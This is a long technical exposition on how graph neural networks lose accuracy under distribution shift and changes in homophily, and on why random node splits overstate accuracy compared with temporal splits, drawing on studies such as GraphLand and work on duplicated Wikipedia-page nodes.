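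Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *From Phase Transition to Systemic Failure*, tested an extreme offset shared by all the test nodes. They generated graphs in which each node had six features, a numerical target equal to a weighted sum of those features, and links to the five nodes with the most similar features. They trained four GNNs on 500 nodes, then tested them on 200 nodes whose features had a rescaled spread and averages shifted by about five standard deviations. The squared error grew by a factor of 48 to 316, and the correlation between predictions and targets fell by 73 to 89%.

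Averaging over neighbours could not dilute a change that all of them shared. However, the study did not test a model without links, so it doesn't show how much of the lost accuracy came through the graph. The targets also moved. If the offset applied to each of the six features, the average target would have moved by about 12 of the targets' standard deviations, and almost any model fitted to the old range would have predicted poorly that far outside it.

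### Distance from the training nodes

On real graphs nobody knows r, σ or the true rule that links ego-graphs to labels. Theory there has to rely on something measurable, and one candidate is how far a test node lies from the nearest training node. Ma, Deng and Mei (2021), in *Subgroup Generalization and Fairness of Graph Neural Networks*, measure this distance after averaging features over the neighbourhood. For a group m of test nodes, they define

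εₘ = the largest distance from any node in the group to its nearest training node

and prove, for GNNs that first average features and then apply an ordinary neural network, a bound of the form

error on group m ≤ training error + O(c·K·εₘ) + terms that shrink as the training set grows

Here K is the number of classes, and c limits how quickly the label probabilities can change as the averaged features change. The training error also counts correct predictions whose margin is too small. The idea is that a test node close to a training node probably has the same label and receives a similar prediction.

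Ma and colleagues trained four GNNs on 20 random nodes per class in three citation graphs and sorted 1,000 test nodes into five equal groups by distance. Accuracy fell from the nearest group to the furthest in 11 of the 12 combinations of GNN and graph. Sorting by the number of links to the nearest training node gave a similar pattern. Sorting by degree, or by three other measures of how central a node is, gave no consistent trend.

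The result for degree seems to contradict the block model, in which predictions are much less accurate for nodes with two neighbours than for nodes with ten. But the GNNs in the experiments combine at least two steps of neighbours, so the prediction for a paper with two neighbours can still use information from dozens of other papers. Homophily may also vary with degree in real graphs, whereas the calculation above holds it fixed.

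A plain neural network that doesn't use the graph's links also became less accurate with distance, so the distant nodes may just have had unusual words. Ma and colleagues checked this by adding independent noise to every node's features, which made neighbours less alike. The GNNs still became less accurate with distance, but the plain network no longer did on two of the three graphs. Distance in the averaged features therefore affects GNN accuracy for reasons beyond the node's own features.

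The bound assumes that one smooth rule connects averaged features to labels for all nodes, and a change in homophily breaks this assumption. In the block model with ten neighbours, an average of 0.4 means a 99% chance of class +1 if h = 0.9, but only a 15% chance if h = 0.3. A node from the low-homophily graph can therefore have almost the same averaged features as a training node and still belong to the other class.

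### Nodes whose homophily differs from the majority

Homophily also varies within a graph. A node's local homophily is the share of its neighbours that belong to the same class as the node. Ness, Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026) report in *Disentangling Homophily and Rarity* that local homophily in the arXiv graph averages 0.635 but is below 0.25 for 18% of papers.

*Demystifying Structural Disparity in Graph Neural Networks* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) builds such a mixture into the block model and extends the bound of Ma and colleagues. The new bound adds a term that grows with |h(train) − h(m)|, the difference in homophily between the training nodes and the test group. Under this bound, a node can be at risk of misclassification because its averaged features are unusual, or because ordinary averaged features indicate a different class in its neighbourhood than they do among the training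 nodes.

Loveland, Heimann and colleagues (2023), in *On Performance Discrepancies Across Local Homophily Levels in Graph Neural Networks*, calculate when the prediction flips. They use a one-layer linear GNN that sums a node's features with its neighbours', two classes, and features without noise. If the training nodes have homophily h and degree d, and a test node has homophily h + α, then the score for the correct class is 1 + bα and the score for the wrong class is −bα, where

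b = d/(1 + d(2h − 1))

With h = 0.9 and d = 10, b is 10/9, and the model predicts the wrong class once α falls below −0.45, which means a local homophily below 0.45. Bahi's formula gives the same threshold, and counting votes confirms it. If four of a node's ten neighbours share its class, that class gets five votes, including the node's own, and the other class gets six.

If training homophily is low enough, b becomes negative, and the nodes that fail are those with unusually high homophily. In this theory, the model therefore does badly on whichever kind of node is rare in training. Loveland and colleagues found this pattern in artificial two-class graphs of 5,000 nodes. At h = 0.9 the standard GNNs were least accurate on low-homophily nodes, and at h = 0.1 on high-homophily nodes. In two real graphs with high homophily, all the GNNs scored below a plain neural network on the nodes with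 the lowest local homophily.

Mao and colleagues tested the effect of shift by training models only on nodes that follow the majority pattern of their graph and evaluating them only on the minority that do not. PubMed is a citation graph of medical papers, and Chameleon and Squirrel are low-homophily graphs of Wikipedia pages.

| Graph | GCN, random split | GCN, majority to minority | Plain network, majority to minority |
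|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | 89.2% | 51.0% | 68.4% |
| arXiv | 73.0% | 34.9% | 33.2% |
| Chameleon | 75.1% | 43.4% | 34.8% |
| Squirrel | 58.1% | 32.1% | 24.6% |

The GCN lost between 26 and 38 percentage points. On PubMed, using the links reduced accuracy, since the plain network was 17 points more accurate. But the two GCN columns use different test nodes, so the losses reflect both distribution shift and how hard the nodes are to classify. The arXiv row suggests that difficulty plays a large part. A plain network doesn't use links, yet it scored only 33.2% on the minority papers, compared with 55.5% on the ordinary test papers in the 2020 experiments. The comparison is rough because those experiments used a different split and a wider training set, but papers that cite outside their subject probably also have less typical abstracts.

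### Rare, or just low in homophily?

In a graph with high homophily, low-homophily nodes are both rare and short of helpful neighbours, so either property could explain the errors. Ness and colleagues separated the two properties by also studying low-homophily graphs, where the rare nodes are those with many neighbours of their own class. They registered their analysis plan in July 2026, before running the experiments, and trained six GNNs and a plain network 30 times on each of five datasets. Their main score is macro-F1, which ranges from 0 to 1. It combines missed cases and false alarms into a score for each class, then averages those scores.

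In PubMed and the arXiv graph, every model did worse on the rare, low-homophily nodes than on the test set as a whole. The gap was 0.36 on PubMed and 0.33 on arXiv for the GCN, and 0.21 and 0.10 for the plain network. The symmetric theory predicts similar gaps for rare high-homophily nodes in the other three datasets, but these did not appear consistently. In Amazon-ratings, a product graph with five rating classes, every model did better on the rare nodes, the GCN by 0.41. The other two datasets gave small or mixed gaps, and part of the apparent difficulty arose because the rare groups contained more nodes from hard classes.

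Ness and colleagues then rewired links around the rare nodes while keeping every node's degree and every model's weights fixed. Raising local homophily improved the predictions on PubMed and arXiv. The arxiv-year dataset has the same papers and citations as arXiv but uses publication periods as labels, which gives it low homophily. Lowering local homophily there made the rare nodes more typical but their predictions worse, which suggests that rarity was not the problem.

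Earlier theory may have missed this because it mostly used two classes. Bahi extends the signal to K classes, assuming that neighbours from other classes are spread evenly among them. The factor 2h − 1 then becomes

(hK − 1)/(K − 1)

which changes sign at h = 1/K instead of 1/2. Amazon-ratings counts as a low-homophily graph because its average local homophily is 0.38, but with five classes the factor is still positive, at about 0.22. More neighbours from a node's own class therefore strengthen a signal that the model already uses in the right direction. With the 40 subjects of the arXiv graph, a fall in h from 0.9 to 0.3 reduces the factor from 0.90 to 0.28 but does not reverse it. Low-homophily papers are then mainly harder. Reversal remains possible when the other neighbours concentrate in one wrong subject, as they did for the operating-systems paper P with its three machine-learning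 neighbours.

In *Does Homophily Help in Robust Test-time Node Classification?*, Jiang, Qiu and Huang (2025) proved for the block model that a frozen classifier makes fewer errors on the test graph if homophily was high in training and rises further, or was low and falls further. In their experiments, removing links between classes improved a fixed GNN on later arXiv papers, and removing links within classes improved one on Chameleon, where 23% of links were within a class. The Chameleon result agrees with the theorem but not with the rewiring result on arxiv-year. Deleting links also reduced the nodes' degree, which Ness and colleagues held constant, and this may explain the difference. A graph in which neighbours from other classes follow a regular pattern may also behave more like the two-class model.

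### How much retraining recovers on real graphs

Ness and colleagues also retrained their models, giving extra weight to whichever homophily group had the highest error. The GCN on PubMed originally scored 0.88 on the whole test set and 0.51 on the low-homophily nodes. Retraining only the last few layers, which use each node's description but not the graph, raised the low-homophily score to 0.62, and retraining the entire model raised it to 0.63. So the averaged descriptions still contained useful information about these nodes that the original classifier had not used.

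Even so, full retraining closed only 28% to 46% of the original gap on PubMed and arXiv for the GCN and a version of the GNN of Hamilton and colleagues. The rest of the gap may remain because some nodes are truly harder to predict, although Ness and colleagues point out that failing to close it doesn't prove that the information is missing. The gains often came with lower accuracy on the other nodes, and forming the groups required the true labels of neighbours, including some in the test set.

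A GNN can lose accuracy on a later graph even if its accuracy on each kind of neighbourhood stays the same, because the mix of neighbourhoods can change. Low-homophily nodes make up 14% of PubMed, and the GCN's accuracy on them is about 43 percentage points lower than on the rest. If their share rose to 30% and nothing else changed, overall accuracy would fall by about seven points.

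## Why does a random split give too favourable a picture?

A random test set has almost the same mix of nodes as the training set, so a random split of today's PubMed cannot show how much accuracy a GCN would lose if low-homophily papers became more common. Suppose 5% of a graph's nodes belong to a new research area. A random test set of 10,000 nodes will contain about 500 of them, give or take 22. A random split also gives the training and test sets nearly the same mix of years, regions and labelling habits, including those that nobody recorded.

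### Spurious features still work

A feature that correlates with the label only in the training environment will therefore correlate with it in a random test set too. In the linked group of ten papers, the model that relied partly on the citation index beat the stable model until the offset changed. The offset doesn't change in a random test set, so the less reliable model would rank first, and a larger random test set would only make that ranking look more certain.

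A random split can do harm before the final test. Researchers usually set aside a second group of labelled nodes, the validation set, to choose the number of layers or decide when to stop training. If they pick this set at random, they will favour the settings that best exploit spurious features. *Open Graph Benchmark* avoids this on the arXiv graph by validating on papers from 2018, after the training period.

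A random split also puts labels from the future into the training set. If 300 papers on a new topic appear in 2019 and half of all nodes are used for training, the model learns from about 150 of those papers and is tested on the rest. A model trained on papers up to 2017 has no examples of the topic to learn from, and neither does anyone who has to classify the first papers on a topic.

### Test nodes sit beside labelled nodes

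If a share t of the nodes is in the training set, a random test node with d neighbours has at least one training neighbour with probability

1 − (1 − t)ᵈ

| Neighbours d | 5% of nodes in training | 10% in training | 50% in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 19% | 75% |
| 10 | 40% | 65% | 99.9% |
| 30 | 79% | 96% | nearly 100% |

Both ends of this range are common. Bazhenov and colleagues report that most *Open Graph Benchmark* datasets put at least half of the nodes in training, while tests on the classic citation graphs typically train on no more than 10%.

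A GNN does not take the labels of a node's neighbours as input, but it can still benefit from them. Training fits the weights to predict a labelled neighbour's subject from its ego-graph, which overlaps with the test node's. If an unrecorded workshop pushed both papers into an unexpected subject, a flexible GNN can memorise the training paper's label and repeat it for the test paper, whose input is similar. This is one reason to expect accuracy to fall with distance from the nearest training node, as Ma and colleagues found in 2021, and a random split keeps that distance short.

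Label propagation, an older method that ignores features and passes known labels along the links, gives an idea of how much nearby labels help. In *Pitfalls of Graph Neural Network Evaluation* (2018), Shchur, Mumme and colleagues tested it on Cora with 20 labelled papers per class. It correctly classified 74.4% of the test papers, compared with 58.2% for a plain neural network that used only the words and 81.5% for a GCN.

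New nodes may not have this advantage. A paper submitted today has references but no citations yet, whereas a random test paper from 2012 has both. The new paper may still have plenty of labelled neighbours if it mostly cites old, labelled papers, but an account on a newly opened platform may have none. The bias from this source therefore depends on how new nodes connect to the graph, which a random split does not measure.

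### Test features enter training

In the transductive setting, a GNN can also learn from the test nodes' features, for example through message passing. Suppose paper P from the worked example is in the training set and its neighbour A is in the test set. P's score for machine learning was 2 with A in the average. Without A, the average of the remaining three papers is (2.67, 1.33) and the score is 1.33. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the penalty on P, so the words in A's abstract influence the weights. When a random split puts half the nodes in the test set, about 99.9% of training nodes with ten neighbours have at least one test neighbour.

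The other route is batch normalisation, a step that many networks insert between layers. It puts each number a in a node's description on a common scale:

z = γ·(a − μ)/σ + β

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that number over the batch, meaning all the nodes processed together, and γ and β are learned during training. Suppose the number averages 4 among the training nodes and 6 among an equal number of test nodes, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. A training node with a value of 5 is one standard deviation above the mean if the batch contains only training nodes. If the batch contains both groups, the mean is 5, so the same node is at the mean. Adding test nodes to the batch changes a training node's normalized value even if its ego-graph contains no test nodes.

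Only two numbers per feature pass through this route, and training can offset much of their effect through γ and β, so it probably usually matters less than message passing. But its effect can be large when batches have a consistent make-up, as Maguire and Dasmahapatra (2026) showed in *Mini-Batch Class Composition Bias in Link Prediction*. Their task was to distinguish real links from invented ones. Suppose a network gives every real link a 1 and every invented link a 0. In a batch with equal numbers of each, normalisation turns these into +1 and −1. In a batch with 90% real links, it turns them into +0.33 and −3. Training batches are usually half real, and models can come to rely on this. When Maguire and Dasmahapatra gave trained models a batch of only real links, most of the models classified about half of them as invented.

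Leaving the test nodes out of the training error does not close either route. In *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability*, Maganti (2026) criticises studies that do this and call the result inductive, because the GNN still processes the whole graph. Training on random pieces of the graph has the same problem if the pieces include test nodes. The reliable way to close both routes is to delete the test nodes and their links before training and restore them only for prediction.

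The test gives the model information that it would not have in use, unless its users retrain it whenever new nodes arrive. This information need not help the model. Maganti found that it lowered a GNN's score on a graph of Bitcoin transactions.

### Duplicated nodes on both sides

Sometimes the test set contains near-copies of training nodes. Platonov, Diskin and colleagues found this in Chameleon and Squirrel, the two graphs of Wikipedia pages (*A critical look at the evaluation of GNNs under heterophily*, 2023). Each page's label is one of five levels of monthly traffic. In Squirrel, 48 pages have a recorded traffic of exactly 370,193 and the same 15 neighbours. In Chameleon, 92 pages have a traffic of 14,480 and the same 18 neighbours. Pages can naturally share neighbours, but so many are very unlikely to share an exact traffic figure as well.

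Of Squirrel's 5,201 nodes, 2,978 are duplicates, as are 1,387 of Chameleon's 2,277. A random split scatters each group of duplicates across the training and test sets. If half the nodes are in training, a page with three copies has an 87.5% chance of having at least one of them in the training set. A model can then find the right label by matching lists of neighbours, without learning anything about what makes a page popular.

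GraphSAGE, the GNN of Hamilton and colleagues, was 74.9% accurate on Chameleon's duplicates and 46.2% accurate on its other pages. On Squirrel the figures were 51.7% and 34.7%. (The Chameleon figures imply an overall accuracy of about 64%, but the same paper's comparison of models lists 50.2% for GraphSAGE, so the two experiments probably used different settings.)

Platonov and colleagues then removed the duplicates and compared 17 models on the original and filtered graphs. The first three models in this table are GNNs designed for graphs with low homophily.

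| Model | Squirrel, original | Squirrel, filtered | Chameleon, original | Chameleon, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSGNN | 68.9% (1st) | 35.9% (10th) | 77.9% (1st) | 40.6% (4th) |
| GloGNN | 61.2% (3rd) | 35.1% (14th) | 70.0% (3rd) | 25.9% (17th) |
| FAGCN | 47.6% (4th) | 41.1% (1st) | 64.2% (5th) | 41.9% (1st) |
| GCN | 39.1% (6th) | 39.5% (2nd) | 50.2% (10th) | 40.9% (3rd) |

Some of the drop may come from having less training data, since filtering leaves only 890 pages in Chameleon. But a shortage of data would not explain why the GCN lost nothing on Squirrel while FSGNN lost 33 points. The models differed greatly in how well they could exploit the copies, and the original rankings partly reflected that ability.

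The duplicates also make the losses that Mao and colleagues measured on these two graphs hard to interpret, because the random-split accuracies they reported for a GCN are far above what any of the 17 models achieved on the filtered versions. Researchers still use the original versions. *Efficient Dynamic Algorithms for Graph Neural Networks with Non-Linear Propagation* (2026) calls their splits standard and includes the original graphs in its main results. The filtered graphs are in an appendix, where the best score for an existing method on filtered Chameleon is 44.0%.

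### How 10,000 test nodes can be worth 917

Error bars on random-split results also tend to be too small, because the usual formula for the standard error leaves out the correlation between errors on linked test nodes.

The accuracy on n test nodes is an average of n outcomes, each right or wrong. If the error rate is p, each outcome has variance p(1 − p), and each correlated pair adds to the variance of the average. Wang, Neville and colleagues (2011), in *Correcting Bias in Statistical Tests for Network Classifier Evaluation*, give the result:

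variance = (p(1 − p)/n) · (1 + ρ·|L|/n)

where ρ is the average correlation between the errors of linked nodes and |L| is the number of linked pairs, counted once in each direction.

For example, a test set might have 10,000 nodes in 100 groups of 100, with a correlation of 0.1 between the errors of any two nodes in the same group. Each node shares its group with 99 others, so |L|/n = 99 and the last factor is 1 + 0.1 × 99 = 10.9. The effective sample size, meaning the number of independent nodes that would give the same precision, is 10,000/10.9, or about 917. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/917), or 1.3 percentage points, compared with 0.4 from the usual formula. A 95% interval should therefore run from about 77.4% to 82.6%, but the usual formula gives 79.2% to 80.8%.

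Adding nodes to the same groups hardly helps. With 1,000 nodes in each of the 100 groups, the test set grows to 100,000 nodes but gives only as much information as 991 independent ones, and adding more nodes to these groups can never raise that figure above 1,000. Adding new groups of the same size helps much more, because doubling the number of groups doubles the equivalent number of independent nodes.

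The relevant correlation is between errors, and it may be much weaker than the correlation between labels. If the features explain why two neighbouring papers share a subject, the remaining errors can be almost independent.

### Where the idea came from

Jensen and Neville (2002) applied the idea of effective sample size, already familiar in the study of time series and maps, to linked data in *Linkage and Autocorrelation Cause Feature Selection Bias in Relational Learning*. They recorded whether each of 1,383 films took more than $2 million in its opening weekend. They then gave a random attribute to every film, studio, director, producer and actor, and had an algorithm choose the attribute that best predicted the takings. None of the attributes had any real predictive value, so the algorithm should have chosen each of the five types in about 20% of trials, but it chose the studios' attributes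 in 74%.

This happens because films from one studio tend to have similar takings and all share the studio's random attribute. A chance match between the attribute and one big studio's success therefore counts once for every film the studio made. When Jensen and Neville assigned the takings at random, the studios' share of wins fell to 21%.

Jensen and Neville identified two conditions that together shrink the effective sample. Many objects must link to the same neighbour (concentrated linkage), and objects that share a neighbour must have similar labels (autocorrelation). Directors satisfied only the second condition. Films by the same director had even more similar takings than films by the same studio, but most directors had made few films in the sample, and the effective sample size for directors' attributes was still 1,164. For studios' attributes, the estimate was 36. Jensen and Neville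 considered that figure almost certainly too low, because the sample contained 128 studios and they proved that the effective sample size equals the number of studios in the extreme case where all of a studio's films have the same outcome.

This work covered feature selection, and a companion paper, *Autocorrelation and Linkage Cause Bias in Evaluation of Relational Learners* (Jensen and Neville, 2002), covered model evaluation.

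### Repeated splits and network cross-validation

Researchers often deal with noisy scores by repeating the random split, say ten times, and applying a significance test to the results. But the scores vary less than they would on ten separate graphs, because the ten test sets come from the same graph and overlap. If each test set contains 210 of a graph's 300 nodes, any two share 147 nodes on average, so they include much the same difficult nodes.

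Wang and colleagues calculate how much variance goes missing. Let m be the number of nodes in the graph, and let q be the probability that a node which the model tends to get wrong is in fact misclassified in a given split. If errors on different nodes are independent, the variance between splits is

(p(1 − p)/n) · [1 − ((n − 1)/(m − 1)) · ((q − p)/(1 − p))²]

With m = 300, n = 210, p = 0.1 and q = 0.9, the square bracket equals 0.45, so more than half of the variance is missing even before any correlation between nodes is considered. Two equally good models can then look different. In earlier experiments, members of the same group found that a test meant to give false alarms 5% of the time could give them up to 50% of the time.

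Their remedy, which appeared in a journal in 2012, was network cross-validation. It works as follows:

1. Divide all the nodes into k test sets that do not overlap.
2. For each test set, choose training nodes from the rest of the graph.
3. Keep any remaining nodes in the graph without labels, and predict them together with the test nodes.
4. Score only the test nodes.

Each node then counts once, which greatly reduces the false alarms. However, small test sets make real differences hard to detect. In simulations on 300 nodes, network cross-validation detected a four-point difference in error rate only 20% of the time. Wang and colleagues therefore returned to overlapping random splits, estimated ρ from the errors of linked nodes, and used a formula to add the missing variance. This method detected the same difference 80% of the time and kept false alarms low. The formula assumes that all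 linked nodes are equally correlated and all others are independent, which is a rough approximation.

Neither method makes the test nodes less like the training nodes, because every split still comes from one graph and one environment, and the test nodes are still next to labelled ones.

### When another random split changes the ranking

For years researchers compared GNNs on a single fixed split of each citation graph. Shchur and colleagues trained four GNNs on these splits and then on another random split with the same numbers of training, validation and test nodes. The four included GAT, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, and MoNet, which learns its own averaging pattern.

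| Model | Cora, usual split | Cora, other split | PubMed, usual split | PubMed, other split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 81.9% | 79.0% | 79.0% | 69.5% |
| GAT | 82.8% | 77.9% | 77.0% | 69.5% |
| MoNet | 82.2% | 77.9% | 77.7% | 70.7% |
| GraphSAGE (maximum) | 77.4% | 74.5% | 76.6% | 70.3% |

GAT was the most accurate model on Cora with the usual split, but the GCN was the most accurate with the other split. On PubMed, the GCN was the most accurate with the usual split, but its accuracy was 9.5 points lower with the other split, where MoNet was the most accurate.

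The scores differ because there are only 20 labelled papers per class, and some sets of 20 represent their class better than others. This is variance rather than distribution shift, since both splits are random draws from the same graph and neither test set is newer or more unusual than the other on average. Averaging over many splits removes it. Shchur and colleagues ran 100 splits with 20 random starts each. On PubMed the GCN averaged 77.8% with a standard deviation of 2.9 points, so the 69.5% was an unusually bad draw. Across eight datasets, the GCN, the simplest of the GNNs, had the best average rank.

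Averaging results over many random splits does not reveal the effect of distribution shift. A model might be five points less accurate on next year's papers, but no random split of this year's graph contains those papers, so the mean of 100 splits would miss the drop just as a single split would. A small spread between splits is therefore no evidence that a model will stay accurate on later data.

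### When a random split is the right test

Suppose an archive has lost the subject labels of a random 10% of its papers and wants to restore them with a GNN. The unlabelled papers come from the same years as the others, are connected to labelled papers and have features that are available during training. A random split with 10% of the nodes in the test set reproduces these conditions. A temporal split would underestimate the model's accuracy because it would withhold labels that the archive has. Even duplicates are harmless if the archive contains them, since copying the label of an identical paper is a sensible way to restore a missing one.

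The ordinary error bar is also right in this case. Once the model is trained, its prediction for each unlabelled paper is either right or wrong, and the aim is to estimate the share it gets right in this one archive. A random sample of 10,000 papers from a much larger archive gives this estimate with a standard error of 0.4 percentage points at 80% accuracy, however strongly the errors are correlated. The larger error bar applies to a broader claim about how the model would do on other graphs that arise in the same way.

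The defence of random splits fails if labels are not missing at random, as when nobody has investigated the newest accounts. The split must also put a realistic share of nodes in training. A test with half the nodes in training is a poor guide to accuracy on a platform that can afford to label only 5% of its users. On that platform, a user with ten neighbours has only a 40% chance of having at least one labelled neighbour.

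Some graphs are themselves samples from a larger network. Ahmed, Neville and Kompella (2021) studied such graphs in *Network Sampling Designs for Relational Classification* and found that the sampling method can change the measured accuracy. For example, a social network collected by following links outward from a few users will contain too many well-connected people, and so will a test set chosen from it at random.

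## How much accuracy is lost when the test follows time?

A model that will classify new papers, products or users should be tested on nodes that appeared after its training nodes. On such tests, GNNs have scored between 41 points lower and 4 points higher than on random splits, although part of the largest drop arose because one class had become rarer. The broadest evidence comes from *GraphLand*, in which Bazhenov and colleagues ran the same models on the same graphs with both kinds of split. They knew of no earlier comparison that kept the split sizes equal.

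### One graph, three tests

*GraphLand* contains 14 prediction tasks from industry, on graphs of 11,800 to almost 3 million nodes. Ten of the tasks have a temporal split. The other four don't, because two concern road networks, which hardly grow, and two lack the necessary dates. Each of the ten has three tests, all using 50% of the nodes for training, 25% for validation and 25% for testing.

| Test | Training nodes | Graph during training | Graph at test time |
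|---|---|---|---|
| Random | A random half | All nodes | All nodes |
| Temporal, transductive | The oldest half | All nodes | All nodes |
| Temporal, inductive | The oldest half | Only the oldest half | All nodes |

The inductive test needs three snapshots of the graph, one each for training, validation and testing. The training snapshot contains only the oldest half of the nodes and the links among them. Since the graph is growing, the validation snapshot presumably adds the next quarter of the nodes and the test snapshot adds the newest quarter.

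Suppose an early member of a social network has 20 friends, ten of whom were among the later half of members to join. This member has ten neighbours in the training snapshot and 20 in the test snapshot. If links didn't depend on when members joined, the training snapshot would contain a quarter of all links and have half the average degree of the full graph. That difference is enough to change a GCN's output.

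Removing later nodes may not restore the graph to its earlier state. If two old products became popular with the same customers only last month, the link between them could still be in the training snapshot. Features that summarise a long period, such as the share of a product's sales on each weekday, could also include later data. The inductive test may therefore be easier than real use.

### The range of losses

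Bazhenov and colleagues tested four GNNs, several models that ignore links, and some pretrained graph models. The pretrained models were far weaker than the best GNN throughout. The table gives results for the GCN and for a graph transformer that, like GAT, learns how much weight to give each neighbour. Scores are accuracy for the first three tasks and R² (as a percentage) for the rest. Each cell lists results for the random, transductive temporal and inductive temporal splits, in that order.

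| Dataset | Prediction | GCN | Graph transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| hm-categories | Category of an H&M product | 73.4, 56.9, 47.1 | 79.3, 63.3, 59.5 |
| pokec-regions | Home region of a social-network user | 35.1, 11.9, 6.9 | 50.1, 25.1, 17.2 |
| web-topics | Topic of a website | 48.9, 38.2, 37.8 | 50.6, 39.2, 38.8 |
| hm-prices | Price of an H&M product | 79.8, 65.2, 64.3 | 80.9, 69.7, 67.3 |
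| twitch-views | Views of a streamer | 77.1, 68.2, 63.6 | 75.6, 65.8, 60.7 |
| artnet-views | Views of an art creator | 61.0, 54.4, 53.7 | 59.0, 51.7, 52.3 |
| avazu-ctr | Rate of clicks on adverts from a device | 35.0, 37.5, 34.8 | 34.4, 38.3, 36.5 |

The largest losses are on pokec-regions, which has 183 regions. The GCN's accuracy fell by about two thirds under the temporal split, and to 6.9% when training also excluded the later users. Guessing the same region for everyone would be right for 3.0% of these users. On avazu-ctr, however, all four GNNs scored higher under the transductive temporal split than under the random one.

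The random and temporal tests use different test nodes, so the difference in accuracy between them reflects both distribution shift and how hard the nodes are to classify. Any difference between the transductive and inductive temporal tests comes from training, because those two tests use the same nodes.

The age of the labels seems to matter more than their number. Bazhenov and colleagues also trained models on a random 10% of the nodes. On pokec-regions, the GCN scored 35.0% with this split, almost the same as with a random 50% and three times its score with the oldest 50%. It did better with a random 10% than with the oldest 50% on every dataset in the table except avazu-ctr. The test nodes differ here too, but on pokec-regions many old labels were clearly less useful than a few recent ones.

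### When hiding later nodes matters

Hiding the later nodes during training lowered the GCN's accuracy on hm-categories by another 9.9 points and GraphSAGE's by another 11.5. The graph transformer lost 3.8 points and GAT lost 1.9. Perhaps models that learn the weight of each neighbour lose less accuracy when products suddenly have many more neighbours, although on pokec-regions the graph transformer and GAT both lost more points than the GCN.

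On web-topics and artnet-views, by contrast, hiding the later nodes changed every GNN's score by at most 1.5 points, and some scores rose slightly. The median node in these two graphs has two neighbours, compared with 13 in Pokec and 45 in the H&M graph. The average distance between two H&M products is 2.45 steps, and the GNNs had three layers, so most products' ego-graphs would cover much of the graph. Hiding half the nodes therefore changes nearly every training input.

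Density can't be the whole explanation, because the GCN lost only 0.9 points on hm-prices, which uses the same graph as hm-categories. A product's price may depend less than its category does on exactly which products are its neighbors.

The difference between the two temporal tests estimates what an operator would gain by retraining with the new nodes in the graph but without new labels. On pokec-regions, such retraining would raise the graph transformer from 17.2% to 25.1%, and on web-topics it would add less than half a point. Bazhenov and colleagues recommend frequent retraining on new data until more resilient methods exist. Their 10% results suggest that new labels would often help more than new nodes alone.

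### Loss with and without the links

A node's own features also change over time, so even a model that ignores the graph can lose accuracy. *GraphLand* includes two such models for comparison. ResMLP is a plain neural network with the same basic design as the GNNs but no message passing. LightGBM, a popular method in industry, adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. Each model gives the same results in both temporal tests because it uses only the node's own features.

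The next table shows how many points each model lost between the random test and the transductive temporal test. A minus sign means the score rose.

| Dataset | ResMLP | LightGBM | GCN | Graph transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hm-categories | 10.7 | 15.2 | 16.5 | 16.0 |
| pokec-regions | 0.9 | 1.0 | 23.2 | 25.0 |
| web-topics | 9.1 | – | 10.7 | 11.4 |
| hm-prices | 8.5 | 10.4 | 14.6 | 11.2 |
| twitch-views | 1.5 | 23.0 | 9.0 | 9.7 |
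| artnet-views | −6.1 | −6.5 | 6.6 | 7.3 |
| avazu-ctr | 7.7 | 3.4 | −2.5 | −3.9 |

On hm-categories, LightGBM's accuracy fell from 47.3% to 32.1%, almost as much as the GNNs' did. Most of the GNNs' loss on this dataset can therefore be explained without reference to links. The same holds for web-topics, where ResMLP lost 9.1 points (LightGBM exceeded its time limit). Part of that loss may come from a change in the mix of topics, because the score for always guessing a single topic fell from 28.4% to 23.3%.

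On pokec-regions, almost all of the lost accuracy had come from the graph. ResMLP, which doesn't use the graph, scored only 5.1% even on the random split, so it had little accuracy to lose. The features mostly record which parts of a profile a user has filled in, which is of little use for predicting where the user lives. The GNNs therefore relied almost entirely on users' friends to predict regions, and much of what they learned from those friendships didn't hold for later users.

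The art-creator network shows why the overall loss can be misleading. ResMLP and LightGBM predicted views better for later creators than for random ones, while the GNNs predicted them worse. The GCN's advantage over ResMLP shrank from 25 points on the random split to 12 on the time split, so the links still helped, but only about half as much.

On avazu-ctr the opposite happened, and the GCN's advantage grew from 7 points to 17. The published results don't show why. The neighbours of later devices may be more informative, which is a more likely explanation than a wider spread in those devices' true values. A wider spread could raise R² even if the typical error stayed the same, but it would also have helped the models without links, and they got worse.

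Links can also help a model stay accurate when the target changes. On twitch-views, LightGBM's R² fell from 13.4% to −9.6%, worse than predicting the test nodes' average for every node, while the GCN still explained 68% of the variance. A constant prediction fitted to the training nodes scored −22.3%, so the average number of views had moved by about 0.47 standard deviations (the square root of 0.223). ResMLP's small drop on this dataset is unreliable because its temporal score had a standard deviation of 8 points across training runs.

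Subtracting one model's accuracy loss from the other's only roughly separates the causes of the drop, since a GNN and a plain network may fail on different nodes. Each dataset has only one temporal split, so the error bars cover the randomness of training but not how much the loss might change with a different cut-off date.

### Average precision falls when a class becomes rarer

The other three tasks with temporal splits are to find fraudulent websites, banned crowd workers and creators of explicit art. They are scored by average precision. The model ranks all nodes from most to least suspicious. Each positive node then gets a value, the share of positives among the nodes ranked up to and including it, and average precision is the mean of these values. A random ranking scores roughly the share of positives in the test set.

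The share of websites that were fraudulent changed over time. It was 0.66% in the random test set but only 0.15% in the temporal one. Suppose a model catches half of all fraudulent sites and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. At a fraud rate of 0.66%, a quarter of the sites it flags are fraudulent. At 0.15%, only 7% are, even though the model is just as good at telling the two kinds of site apart.

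If a model's detection and false-alarm rates stay the same, the odds that a flagged node is positive shrink in proportion to the odds of the positive class. Applying this rule to the GCN's random-split score gives the estimated score in the last column of the table. This estimate is a minimum because average precision combines many precision values, and the highest ones shrink least.

| Dataset | Positives, random to temporal | GCN, random | GCN, temporal | Minimum if only the class share changed |
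|---|---|---|---|---|
| web-fraud | 0.66% to 0.15% | 15.6 | 4.9 | 4.0 |
| tolokers-2 (banned workers) | 21.8% to 8.6% | 60.5 | 46.7 | 34.1 |
| artnet-exp (explicit art) | 10.0% to 7.8% | 49.8 | 40.6 | 43.2 |

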